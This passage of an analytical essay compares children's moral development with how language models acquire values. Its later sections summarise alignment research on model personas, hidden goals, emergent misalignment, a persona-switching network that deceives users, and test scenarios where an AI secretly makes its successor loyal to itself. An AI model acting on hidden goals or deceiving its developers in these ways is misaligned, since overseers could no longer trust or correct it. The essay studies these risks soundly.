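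These cases are good evidence that a devoted upbringing can fail when something is wrong with the learner, but weaker evidence that the missing part was an innate social drive. Byrnes places those drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and scans of the two original patients showed no damage outside the prefrontal cortex. Their normal reaction to noise also suggests that at least some inborn responses still worked. However, they apparently couldn't learn from rewards and punishments in the usual way. In Pope's three-part formula, the fault would lie in the learning process rather than in the reward circuitry or the environment. Byrnes's formula has no separate term for the learning process because it assumes a brain-like learner.

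The cases also limit Pope's claim that human values survive large changes to the learner. People who have lived with one brain hemisphere since infancy behave much like everyone else, yet three of the seven patients had damage only in the right prefrontal cortex, and two of those three had severe social problems. A much smaller change can evidently do more harm, depending on where it is. Developers who build something close to a human brain therefore can't assume that it will respond to upbringing much as a human would.

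The age at which the damage occurs also matters. The Iowa group had studied more than 25 people who had similar damage as adults, and they generally didn't steal or attack people. They made poor decisions but could still explain social rules. In a later study from the same university, people with early damage were more willing than others to approve of harming someone for their own benefit, while people with adult damage rejected such acts as firmly as healthy people did. An intact prefrontal cortex may therefore be more important for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it.

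Most callous people have no such injury. Typical psychopaths' brains look entirely normal on standard scans, the neurologist Daniel Tranel says in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

An older case shows that upbringing can still affect manners. A patient known as J.P., born in 1912, had severe prefrontal damage, and neither scoldings nor whippings stopped him from wandering miles from home as a small child. Other children disliked him, and he stole cars as a young man, but he had elaborately polite manners. None of the seven Iowa patients had such manners, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that modern children have little opportunity to learn them. J.P. had apparently learned the etiquette of his time without the consideration for others that it is supposed to express.

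### Adopted children with an inherited risk

Children with callous-unemotional traits are a less extreme and much more common case. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* cites estimates that genes account for 42% to 68% of the variation in these traits. But Pasalich and colleagues stress that the traits are malleable in childhood and don't necessarily lead to psychopathy in adults.

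In most families, the same parents provide both the genes and the home. Hyde, Waller and colleagues (2016), in *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors*, separated the two by studying 561 adopted children, half of whom joined their adoptive families within two days of birth. The birth mothers reported their own history of serious antisocial behaviour. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers filmed them tidying up with their adoptive mothers for three minutes and counted remarks such as "good job". At 27 months, the adoptive mothers answered questions about callous behaviour in the children, such as a lack of guilt.

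Children whose birth mothers had a more serious antisocial history were more callous on average, by 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of severity, although those mothers had little or no contact with them. Each standard deviation of praise was associated with 0.19 standard deviations less callousness. The association with praise remained after the researchers adjusted for the child's callousness at 18 months, which matters because a callous toddler may attract less praise.

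The inherited risk also depended on the adoptive home, and frequent praise from an unrelated adoptive mother seemed to cancel the measured risk. The link between the birth mother's history and the child's callousness was 0.24 where adoptive mothers gave little praise and 0.01 where they gave a lot.

These effects are small, since standardized effects of 0.16 and 0.19 correspond to about 3% and 4% of the variation between children. The researchers measured praise in 334 of the families, for three minutes each, and did not assign mothers at random to praise more. Few of the children had serious behaviour problems, and the adoptive families were well off, with typical incomes above $100,000 a year. Hyde and colleagues also cite a study of identical twins that found little evidence that harsher parenting made one twin more callous than the other. But callous behaviour at 27 months had predicted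 teachers' reports of antisocial behaviour at age seven in the same group, so the questionnaire probably measured more than a passing phase.

The children may have inherited fearlessness. In a companion paper, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour*, Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues found that fearless birth mothers tended to have fearless toddlers, and that these toddlers were more callous at 27 months. Very positive adoptive parenting again reduced the risk of callousness. A fearless child may learn little from a scolding, but can still enjoy pleasing someone. Because both papers used the same sample, the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

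If the finding holds, a better upbringing can make up for a somewhat unfavourable disposition. That is more hopeful than the Iowa cases, but praise can only influence a child who likes it, as these toddlers presumably did, at least to some extent. The result is therefore evidence about learners with weak or unusual social drives, and much less so about a learner with none.

### Learners unlike any child

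Viteri expects nurture to outweigh nature in a capable enough AI, partly because of what AI researchers call the bitter lesson. This is the observation that methods that learn from scratch with large amounts of computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in. Viteri concludes that a system's training data is a better guide to its behaviour than its construction. For example, reading about ancient Rome is a better way to predict what a chatbot will write about it than examining the chatbot's internal numbers.

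Viteri also thinks that few kinds of mind work well. Sufficiently accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop similar internal features, such as curve detectors. Values are made out of concepts, so Viteri expects them to converge too. Octopuses that invented the same kind of AI as humans would first have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade, and therefore cooperation on an enormous scale, so Viteri expects that they would have reasonably human values by then.

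But the example of Rome is about what a system knows, and a system can know a great deal about kindness without being kind. The octopuses have also had to get along with one another for a very long time, unlike an AI fresh from training. Viteri concedes much of this, acknowledging that a fast machine might become able to destroy people well before any pressure to cooperate made it wise. Viteri also leaves open whether large-scale cooperation requires human values. Viteri concludes that alignment researchers should act as good parents and make sure that an AI gains wisdom before power.

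The Iowa patients give some support to each side. Most of them had normal intelligence, and the one without social problems scored lower than most of the others, so intelligence alone did not produce concern for other people. But none of the three adults could live independently, which fits Viteri's idea that minds without social sense don't work very well, though a mind that works badly in this way can still do a lot of harm.

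A commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* defends comparing AI with humans by arguing that people who expected the two to be similar were better at predicting the success of brain-inspired networks and the need for long training. That record is a reason to take the comparison seriously. But both predictions concern how AI systems become capable, and they could be right even if those systems end up with aims quite different from human ones.

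Yudkowsky's example of a failed upbringing is the Soviet Union, where posters and childhood indoctrination did not produce perfectly selfless workers. He argues that human brains will not develop selflessness in response to any known childhood. If he is right, the adults who taught the children weren't selfless either, so the children were hearing about a value that nobody around them held. Socialized adults already hold the values they pass on, so the Soviet case is a poor test of what they can do.

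If Soviet children ignored the posters because they cared more about themselves and their families, a learner without those drives might accept lessons in selflessness that children reject. But resistance also protects children from bad teaching. Yudkowsky notes that abused children are more likely than others to abuse their own children, yet a good many grow into upstanding adults. A learner that accepted whatever it was taught would depend entirely on having good teachers.

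## Where the first socialized adults got their values

Being raised by adults who care about others can't fully explain why children come to care about others. If it did, every generation would have learned to care from the one before. But some distant ancestors of modern humans had no norms about sharing or fairness, so at least some later generations must have become more prosocial than their elders could have taught them to be.

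This regress shows less than it may seem to, because whatever started a process may contribute little to it today. In a simple model, prosociality comes in units. Each generation passes on 90% of what it has, and the next adds 1 unit of its own from innate drives, new ideas or luck. People with nothing to inherit reach 1 unit. Their children reach 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, the tenth generation reaches 6.5, and the level gradually approaches 10. By then, upbringing supplies nine-tenths of what each child ends up with, although the level would have stayed at zero without the unit that each generation adds.

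Real prosociality doesn't come in units, but the example separates the history of the species from the life of one child. The argument from human values works only if crude drives are enough to produce those values within a single lifetime. In the example, a child without the social scaffold would reach 1 unit, even though the process started with such units.

### What could have started the chain

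Parental care is the most obvious starting point, since mammals provided it long before anyone had norms. Biologists use Hamilton's rule to explain why animals help their relatives in general. A gene for helping can spread if rB > C, where B is the recipient's gain in offspring, C is the helper's loss, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the gain must be more than twice the loss. Once people have an urge to comfort a crying baby, a stranger's baby may trigger it too.

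Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) traces our most cherished values back to innate social instincts, but stresses how unpredictable the results can be. Byrnes imagines a designer who gave humans their drives 100,000 years ago and returns today. She would recognize our liking for sweet food, but would hardly have expected video games, or people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. So innate drives may have started the chain of socialization without determining which values it would produce.

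Kinship also leaves much of human cooperation unexplained. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020) notes that people cooperate with unrelated people in brief encounters, which other vertebrates rarely do. One proposed explanation is cultural group selection, in which groups with more cooperative norms outcompete other groups, so their norms spread. Selection between groups works less well on genes because migration keeps mixing them. Someone who marries into the next valley brings their genes but may adopt the local customs, so the two valleys can remain culturally different. The theory is controversial, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

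Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people adopt and enforce whatever norms they find. People seem to evaluate norms and shape them to suit themselves. If so, some norms could have started without any kindness. Families who fish the same lake might agree on a limit because each wants fish next year, and their grandchildren might grow up thinking that overfishing is wrong.

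Heyes suggests an even simpler origin. Humans and other animals tend to like what is familiar, and surprises are often unpleasant. Someone who sees a neighbour behave oddly may therefore become less friendly, without meaning to teach the neighbour anything. This is enough to discourage people from breaking with custom, but it would protect cruel customs as readily as kind ones, so it doesn't explain why so many norms favour helping.

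Human temperament may have changed as well. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019) considers why humans might have evolved to be less prone to angry, impulsive violence. One suggestion is that conflict between groups favoured people who cooperated with their own side. But according to the paper, humans and chimpanzees behave too similarly for this to easily explain the difference.

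### Genes and norms changing together

These explanations can work together. In gene-culture coevolution, genes influence what people learn from one another, and what they learn influences which genes spread. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) presents a computer simulation of how this process might have produced norm psychology, which is people's readiness to follow and enforce rules.

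The simulation has 500 groups of 16 people. In each of 40 rounds, everyone decides whether to contribute to a joint project. Contributing lowers a person's own payoff but benefits the whole group, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. People can also give up some of their own payoff to punish those who don't contribute. Two moral rules, to contribute and to punish shirkers, exist from the start.

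Each person inherits a number, α, for how much they care about following the rules. Roughly speaking, they give the rules a weight of α and their own payoff a weight of 1 − α. Nobody starts with an α above 0.05, and at that level a person follows a rule only if its moral value is at least 19 times the payoff they give up (0.95/0.05). At an α of 0.3, the moral value need only be about 2.3 times that payoff.

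The process then goes like this:

1. By chance, a few groups contain more people who care about the rules, and some of these people punish shirkers at their own expense.
2. Where enough people punish, shirking no longer pays, so even selfish members contribute.
3. These groups produce more and are more likely to survive and multiply. Within each group, people who ignore the rules still tend to do better, which pulls α back down.
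4. Half of each group moves elsewhere every generation, which keeps the groups genetically similar. But newcomers adapt to the people around them, so some groups remain much more cooperative than others.
5. The cooperative groups spread, and people with a higher α spread with them.

In a typical run, α rose slowly for about 1,200 generations, and then cooperation increased sharply within roughly a hundred. Where the process succeeded, over 80% of people usually contributed, although the average α was only 0.2 to 0.4. Some had internalized the rules and punished shirkers, while others cooperated to avoid punishment.

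The emphasis of the rules also mattered. When they valued contributing twice as highly as punishing, only about 3% of people ended up contributing. Kido and Takezawa suggest that people who internalized such rules were easy to exploit. Under the same rules, over 70% contributed when people started out with a tendency to copy the majority, which could have evolved for other reasons. In these runs, conformity usually supported cooperation at first, and punishment took over later.

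A simulation can show that a process is possible, but not that it happened. This one also starts with a fixed set of moral rules, so it explains how people might have come to care about rules, but not who came up with them. Its agents care about their payoffs and about following rules but have no sympathy for anyone, so they could form a society where people behave well but feel very little affection for each other.

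### Soares on the peculiarity of human kindness

If human kindness has a history like this, a different history might have produced something else. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, argues for this in the essay *Niceness is unnatural*, which responds to the hope that AI systems will become kind if they grow up among other agents and are rewarded for playing nicely. That hope has some support, since sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. People are fairly good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so real caring seems to be an advantage.

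Soares replies that kindness is only one way to get those benefits. Kind ancestors presumably had more children because they found it easier to form alliances and win trust. But an agent could also win trust through a long record of honesty, by letting others inspect its thinking, or by merging with its allies. Companies do something similar when they rely on contracts and audits to cooperate for years.

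Minds that adopt some of each other's goals could still differ in how long they stay patient, how they deal with cheats, and how they distinguish tolerance from friendship. Empathy may also depend on how a mind understands others. Humans may understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI with separate machinery might fully understand the pain without being bothered by it.

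Soares's last point is that an AI might drop its niceness after reflecting on it. Suppose an AI is nice only to people it can see, and then notices the inconsistency. It could extend its niceness to everyone, but it could also decide that the niceness was a mistake.

The existence of alternatives to kindness is hard to deny, but a long list of them doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. The argument is also strongest against the idea that an AI would develop kindness from scratch. A system that learns from people who are already kind can observe many of the details that Soares thinks it would otherwise get wrong, though it might not come to care about them.

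### What culture carries across lifetimes

Pope puts more emphasis on learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he estimates that a brain adjusts itself about twice a second, or roughly 1.2 billion times in twenty years, while genetic evolution makes one adjustment per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate treats all adjustments as equally useful, but it could be off by a factor of a thousand without changing the conclusion.

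Pope adds that our brains may not differ much from those of our ancestors, but the information available to children has improved enormously because earlier generations distilled what they learned in their lifetimes. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* compares this to making "bespoke training data" for children. For example, a child can learn in an afternoon that one person should cut the cake and the other choose, without going through the quarrels that led people to adopt the rule.

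Byrnes objects that culture grows only partly through transmission. People also have to judge which ideas to keep and build on, or they would pass on nonsense as efficiently as anything else. People can test factual beliefs against the world, since a badly designed bridge may fall down. Byrnes describes a worry, shared by Yudkowsky and Soares, that nothing comparable tests whether a value is good, as when an unjust law lasts for centuries.

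The trial and error behind human norms selected partly for things other than kindness, such as whether a norm helped a group survive or suited the people in power. It led to hospitals and norms of hospitality, but it also sustained slavery for thousands of years. A learner that inherits the results gets the good and bad norms together, unless something in the learner or its teachers helps it choose between them.

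### A language without adult models

Language lets us look more closely at what learners add to what they inherit. Yudkowsky gives the example of children turning makeshift speech into a creole. *Convergence and Emergence* (Coppola, Flaherty and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, well-documented case in Nicaragua.

In the 1970s, a new centre for special education in Managua brought deaf children together. Nobody taught them a sign language. Many had probably used homesigns, the gestures that an isolated deaf child develops with hearing relatives. At school they began to create a shared language, which later pupils learned from them and changed. The community began with 25 young people and now has more than 1,600 signers.

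Many of the first signers are still alive, so researchers can compare them with people who joined later. In *From Seed to System*, Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022) asked 34 deaf signers and 16 hearing Spanish speakers to find out everyday facts such as someone's address or birthday. They counted six kinds of facial and head movements that went with the questions. The table shows the number per 100 questions for three of them.

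| Group | Furrowed brow | Tilted head | Lifted chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing Spanish speakers | 11 | 32 | 27 |
| First signers (joined 1974–1983) | 26 | 20 | 23 |
| Second group (1984–1990) | 60 | 44 | 44 |
| Third group (1993–1999) | 85 | 52 | 28 |

Hearing people rarely furrowed their brows when asking these questions, but a furrowed brow became the youngest signers' main way of marking them. The older signers didn't fully adopt the change, even after many years of talking to younger ones. Kocab and colleagues conclude that the change came from the way children learn. Children in laboratory studies who hear several competing forms also tend to settle on a few and use them consistently, while adults do this less.

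Later signers also turned a pointing gesture into something like a pronoun and used the space around them more systematically. When a woman in a video hands a cup to the person on her right, a signer can show the direction from the woman's point of view or from the viewer's. The first signers mixed the two, but Coppola and colleagues report that the second group, who had learned from them, all used the woman's point of view.

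Hearing children of the first signers learned from much the same kind of signing, but they had no friends to sign with. Some of them became more systematic than their parents, but most didn't, and they never settled on a common system. Adult homesigners with no deaf contacts show even less agreement, and may use a different sign for "dog" with each relative. Learners can add structure that their elders' signing lacked, but they seem to need contact with one another to agree on it.

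This has also happened outside Nicaragua. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (2025) describes Cena, a sign language that arose within a single village.

### How far values behave like language

Children might improve on inconsistent moral teaching in a similar way. Parents who condemn lying also pretend to love a visitor's gift, and a child may insist on a stricter rule than either parent follows. A group of children can also agree on rules without an adult's approval, as the Terezín children did when they demanded equal shares, though they may have picked up that idea in the camp. But no study described here follows a moral rule through successive groups of children the way researchers followed the furrowed brow.

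Language also differs from many values in that each person benefits from doing what everyone else does. If everyone else marks questions with a furrowed brow, a signer who does the same is easier to understand. But when everyone else contributes to a common fund, a selfish person can gain by keeping their money. The simulated groups therefore needed punishment or conformity to keep cooperation going, while the Nicaraguan children mainly needed other people to sign with.

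What a group agrees on also matters more for values than for language. A language works about as well whichever eyebrow movement its speakers choose, but if the children on a playground agree to pick on the smallest child, their agreement does harm. Kido and Takezawa note that following the majority can sustain littering and delinquency as well as cooperation.

The Nicaraguan children had socialized adults around them, including relatives and teachers, though none of those adults could show them a full sign language. They had also inherited brains that evolved among people who used language. The case therefore shows how much today's children can create in a favourable setting, but not how the first humans acquired language or kindness.

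Lack of language may even limit what a learner can understand about other people. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* studied deaf adult homesigners and found that, without language from others, watching people interact did not teach them that someone can hold a mistaken belief. Such an adult could still be kind, but might find it harder to see when a friend is mistaken and needs a warning.

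### Taking up the results

A learner doesn't have to repeat the history that produced a norm. A child can follow the cake rule without ever having seen a fight over cake. An AI system could likewise learn from human norms without living through a thousand generations of competing groups. This seems to be the best reply to the view that AI systems can't learn kindness because of its peculiar origins.

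But the learner needs some way to adopt the norm. In Kido and Takezawa's simulation, the rules in favour of contributing and punishing existed from the first generation, but they had almost no effect while hardly anyone cared about following them (α close to zero).

Heyes and the nativists disagree about how much had to be innate for the first socialized adults to acquire their values. Heyes thinks a modest "starter kit" is enough, made up of powerful general learning, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a strong response to social rewards. This view avoids the regress because simple learning and enforcement come first, and more explicit thinking about rules can build up over generations.

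Even this small set includes a liking for other people's approval, which a machine wouldn't have unless its training or design supplied it. A machine might also adopt norms in another way, but it would have to do more than learn what they are. In the simulation, a person with an α of zero contributes while enough punishers are around but has no reason to continue once they leave.

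## Human-written text as a scaffold

Before training, a language model has no liking for people's approval, so it lacks part of even the small starter kit that Heyes describes. After pretraining, it can still write an apology or an objection to cruelty that most readers would take for human, but it learns to do this through a kind of imitation that no child practises.

### Imitation without a motive

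In pretraining, a model soon needs more than grammar to predict the next word well. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked answer, the model can reliably predict the rest only if it can multiply.

Predicting what people do requires some understanding of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To produce a story like this, a model has to represent what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting moral judgments also requires such representations. For example, a model that predicts the replies to someone who admits reading a friend's diary needs some representation of which excuses readers will accept.

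Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior." If the next letter in a training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context, so learning to predict text also teaches it to produce text. A person who watches a cyclist gets better at predicting what the cyclist will do, but riding a bicycle requires sending commands to one's own muscles, and there is no simple way to turn the prediction into those commands. People therefore need a motive to imitate, and that motive depends on whom they are watching. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

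Byrnes also imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer without social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream and that nobody minds, but will join the queue only if they already like ice cream. Understanding Ahmed's wishes doesn't change that, just as understanding an animal's wishes doesn't stop a hunter from killing it. Most people also react to Ahmed himself. They may feel sorry for him, or decide that only losers buy ice cream at this hour, and the reaction affects whether they want to join him.

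A pretrained model doesn't need either kind of motive. If everyone in a text joins the queue, the model continues the text with somebody joining it.

Children's motives make them selective about whom they copy, as in the experiment where infants preferred to copy speakers of their own language. Developers decide which documents to include in pretraining, but the procedure then trains the model to reproduce a bully's lines as faithfully as a victim's. One advantage is that the model can't ignore a patient teacher for being dull. But the model also lacks the resistance that helps some badly treated children become decent adults.

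Byrnes attributes about 99% of a current model's competent behaviour to imitation and the rest to post-training. In an illustrative example, a model has a 1 in 10<sup>50</sup> chance of producing a difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining then multiplies the chance by 10<sup>47</sup> (about 156 doublings), and all later training multiplies it by 300 (about 8 doublings). That makes pretraining's share 95% rather than 99%, though Byrnes says the example is somewhat made up. The example also concerns what a model is able to do, and a few doublings could still greatly affect whether a model that can write both threats and apologies tends to write apologies.

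### One network, many characters

A pretrained model can write as many different people, so developers have to get one suitable character out of it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, call their account of how this happens the persona selection model. In this account, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. Marks and colleagues say that others had the idea before them and that they aim to name it and collect the evidence.

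Developers can get a rough version of the Assistant without post-training. In 2021, researchers gave a pretrained model fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by a new question, and the model answered in the same manner. On the persona account, post-training takes this further. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains, and the Assistant becomes more like that character.

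This predicts that training a model on descriptions of the Assistant can change its behaviour, even without examples of that behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, when the country did have 38 states. The same reasoning may explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways.

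AI assistants also talk as if they were human without being trained to. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Fictional machines also appear in model output. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it.

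These anecdotes alone are weak evidence, since any system trained on human writing will sound human some of the time. Studies of the networks' internal activity are more informative. Researchers have found patterns of activity that appear when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Another team found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to find and interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

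If the account is right, pretraining on human text produces a network that can play nearly any character, and a particular one is chosen later. This differs from an upbringing, in which the surrounding adults help to form the values of a single person.

### Whether the persona is all there is

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme is a popular cartoon of a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, holding up a smiling mask. In this picture, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals. A well-chosen persona with good values would be enough if the operating-system picture is right, but if the shoggoth picture is right, the decency in human writing may have improved only the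 persona.

In between, a simple mechanism might switch personas. Suppose developers train a network to seem ignorant of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a character who knows about the Games and lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still deceive its users. Another human-like character might also be acting the part of the Assistant, or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful Assistant eventually goes bad.

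The evidence so far is inconclusive. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. A pretrained model would do much the same, so there was no sign of a hidden agent with its own plans.

Another result is harder to explain. The researchers wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose Claude's next task. Heads meant an ordinary probability question, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result of the toss and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across fifty variations, it tended to favour the outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas its pretrained version usually gave each outcome a probability near 50%.

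The network was predicting the user's words, so post-training had influenced more than the Assistant's own lines. The network may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes. The network may also have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

Marks and colleagues expect developers to reuse existing personas unintentionally, because training can adapt a character more easily than it can build a new agent from nothing. But reinforcement learning can produce agents without a human character to copy. Programs that learned chess and Go purely by playing them became very good at pursuing a goal this way. Heavier post-training could therefore make personas less important. The researchers say they saw no clear sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew a lot, but they don't rule it out.

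### Stories about AI

If the Assistant is a character that the network represents as an AI, its behaviour should depend partly on what people have written about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on different texts. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material.

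One model got this text unchanged. For another, the researchers removed about 9% of the main training text, which included most discussion of AI and passages about sinister non-human minds. Two more models got the unchanged text plus machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative.

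The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. In one, the AI has to design its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The researchers had produced roughly 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on textbooks.

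The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |

The model had read thousands of documents about situations like the ones in the test where the figure fell from 45% to 9%. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence, because the model had to apply the lesson to situations that the documents didn't target. But one AI system wrote all the questions, so the good answers may share a tone that a model can pick up.

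Choosing at random would give 50%, which makes the other figures hard to interpret. A score of 45% could mean that the model had absorbed a bad example from the internet, or that it often failed to understand the question. The documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only six points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that good examples help than that adding bad ones hurts.

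The improvement after filtering suggests that existing writing about AI has some bad influence. Perhaps a model that has read little about AI relies instead on what it knows about human assistants, who rarely work against their employers, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Most of the difference between these two models therefore remained after post-training.

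The model that had read about misbehaving AIs finished with a lower rate than the ordinary model, though not as low as the model given good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, a bad example early on may do little harm, or even some good, provided later training teaches the model how to judge it.

The earlier lessons could survive this post-training fairly easily. Its safety examples mostly involved users asking for something dangerous or offensive, whereas the test was about AI systems that deceive people or seek power. AI companies also use forms of reinforcement learning that this study left out. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points and did not protect against emergent misalignment.

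The main limitation is that the study uses multiple-choice tests on small models. Picking the honest one of two options is much easier than staying honest through a long task in which lying would help, and models of this size can't carry out such tasks. The researchers also had the budget for only one training run for each main version, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The study does establish that about 1% of the training text can strongly affect what a model predicts an AI will do, and that this prediction affects the model's answers when it is told that it is an AI.

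### What reading leaves out

A child spends years with a few adults who broadly agree that hitting is wrong, while a model learns from millions of writers who agree about very little. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a mixture of personas, because nothing in pretraining encourages the network to settle on a single "I". The German children in the mentoring trial could take after one particular student, but a model has no such person to follow until developers choose a persona for it.

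Text also isn't addressed to the model. When a father says "give it back", the child is usually holding the toy, but a model may read that sentence thousands of times without ever having anything to give back. Aydin and colleagues believe that people develop empathy and trust by taking part in conversations, and point out that models see huge numbers of conversations in pretraining without taking part in any of them.

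Pretraining constantly corrects the model, but only for bad predictions. If the model predicts a kind reply and the author wrote an insult, training makes the insult more likely in that context, whereas a parent who hears the same insult from a child tries to make it less likely. A model may still learn that people disapprove of insults from text that shows how parents respond to them. But it learns this as a fact about parents, and the disapproval isn't a response to anything the model did.

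Finally, the model doesn't depend on anyone. A child who cheats may lose a playmate and feel the loss for weeks. The people who wrote a training text finished it before training began, so nothing the model outputs can make them like the model less.

A human upbringing supplies all of these things together, so it is hard to tell how much these differences matter. For instance, getting too little comfort may have damaged the Romanian children's drives as well as depriving them of a lesson in kindness. A language model starts without such drives, so a lack of comfort can't harm it in the same way. It could still miss whatever comfort teaches about treating other people, although novels and letters contain a good deal about that too.

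### The proposal to raise a model

Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting the training text to supply some of what is missing, an approach they call "model raising" as opposed to model training. They compare adding values after pretraining to putting lipstick on a pig, and would instead teach values alongside knowledge and skills from the first token.

The rewritten text would have a single narrator. The narrator would say that they are reading *Moby Dick* today before the opening of the novel, so the model wouldn't see the bare text alone. The text would present facts as experiences. For example, a lesson on forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The narrator would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption, and then to dilemmas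 in medicine or law.

Existing language models would do the rewriting, since no team of people could rewrite so much text. Aydin and colleagues criticize the values of such models as superficial, and they acknowledge that the models doing the rewriting would have the same flaw. But models usually misbehave only when users trick them, and nobody would be trying to trick them during the rewriting. Aydin and colleagues hope that a model trained on the rewritten text would hold the same values more firmly than the model that rewrote it.

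The proposal would create a steadier set of elders and a learner whom they address, but the model may not become that learner. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict every line of a dialogue, so it would learn to produce the grandfather's lines as well as the narrator's. Developers could train it only on the narrator's lines, or later introduce the Assistant as the same narrator. The corrections would also remain scripted. If the narrator lies and a teacher objects, the model learns to predict a scene about a lie it never told.

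Aydin and colleagues present these as ideas to consider and report no experiment. The study by Tice and colleagues bears on one part of this, because it compared adding documents about well-behaved AIs throughout training with adding them only near the end. After post-training, the model trained on these documents from the beginning chose the bad action 13.2% of the time. The model trained on them only in about the last 1% of pretraining did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training, the late documents had the larger effect.

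That is some evidence against the idea that values have to come first, at least for small models and simple tests. It is little evidence about the rest of the proposal, since the documents described AI systems from many angles rather than presenting one narrator's memories. The study also did not test whether values learned early are harder for a determined user to get around, which is the main benefit Aydin and colleagues hope for.

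They defend the comparison with children by pointing out that humans are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has aligned. This is close to the argument from human values, but with upbringing instead of crude rewards as the explanation. The confound therefore weakens this defense too, because every child who learned kindness from a grandfather also had a child's innate drives.

### Models trained on the writing of another era

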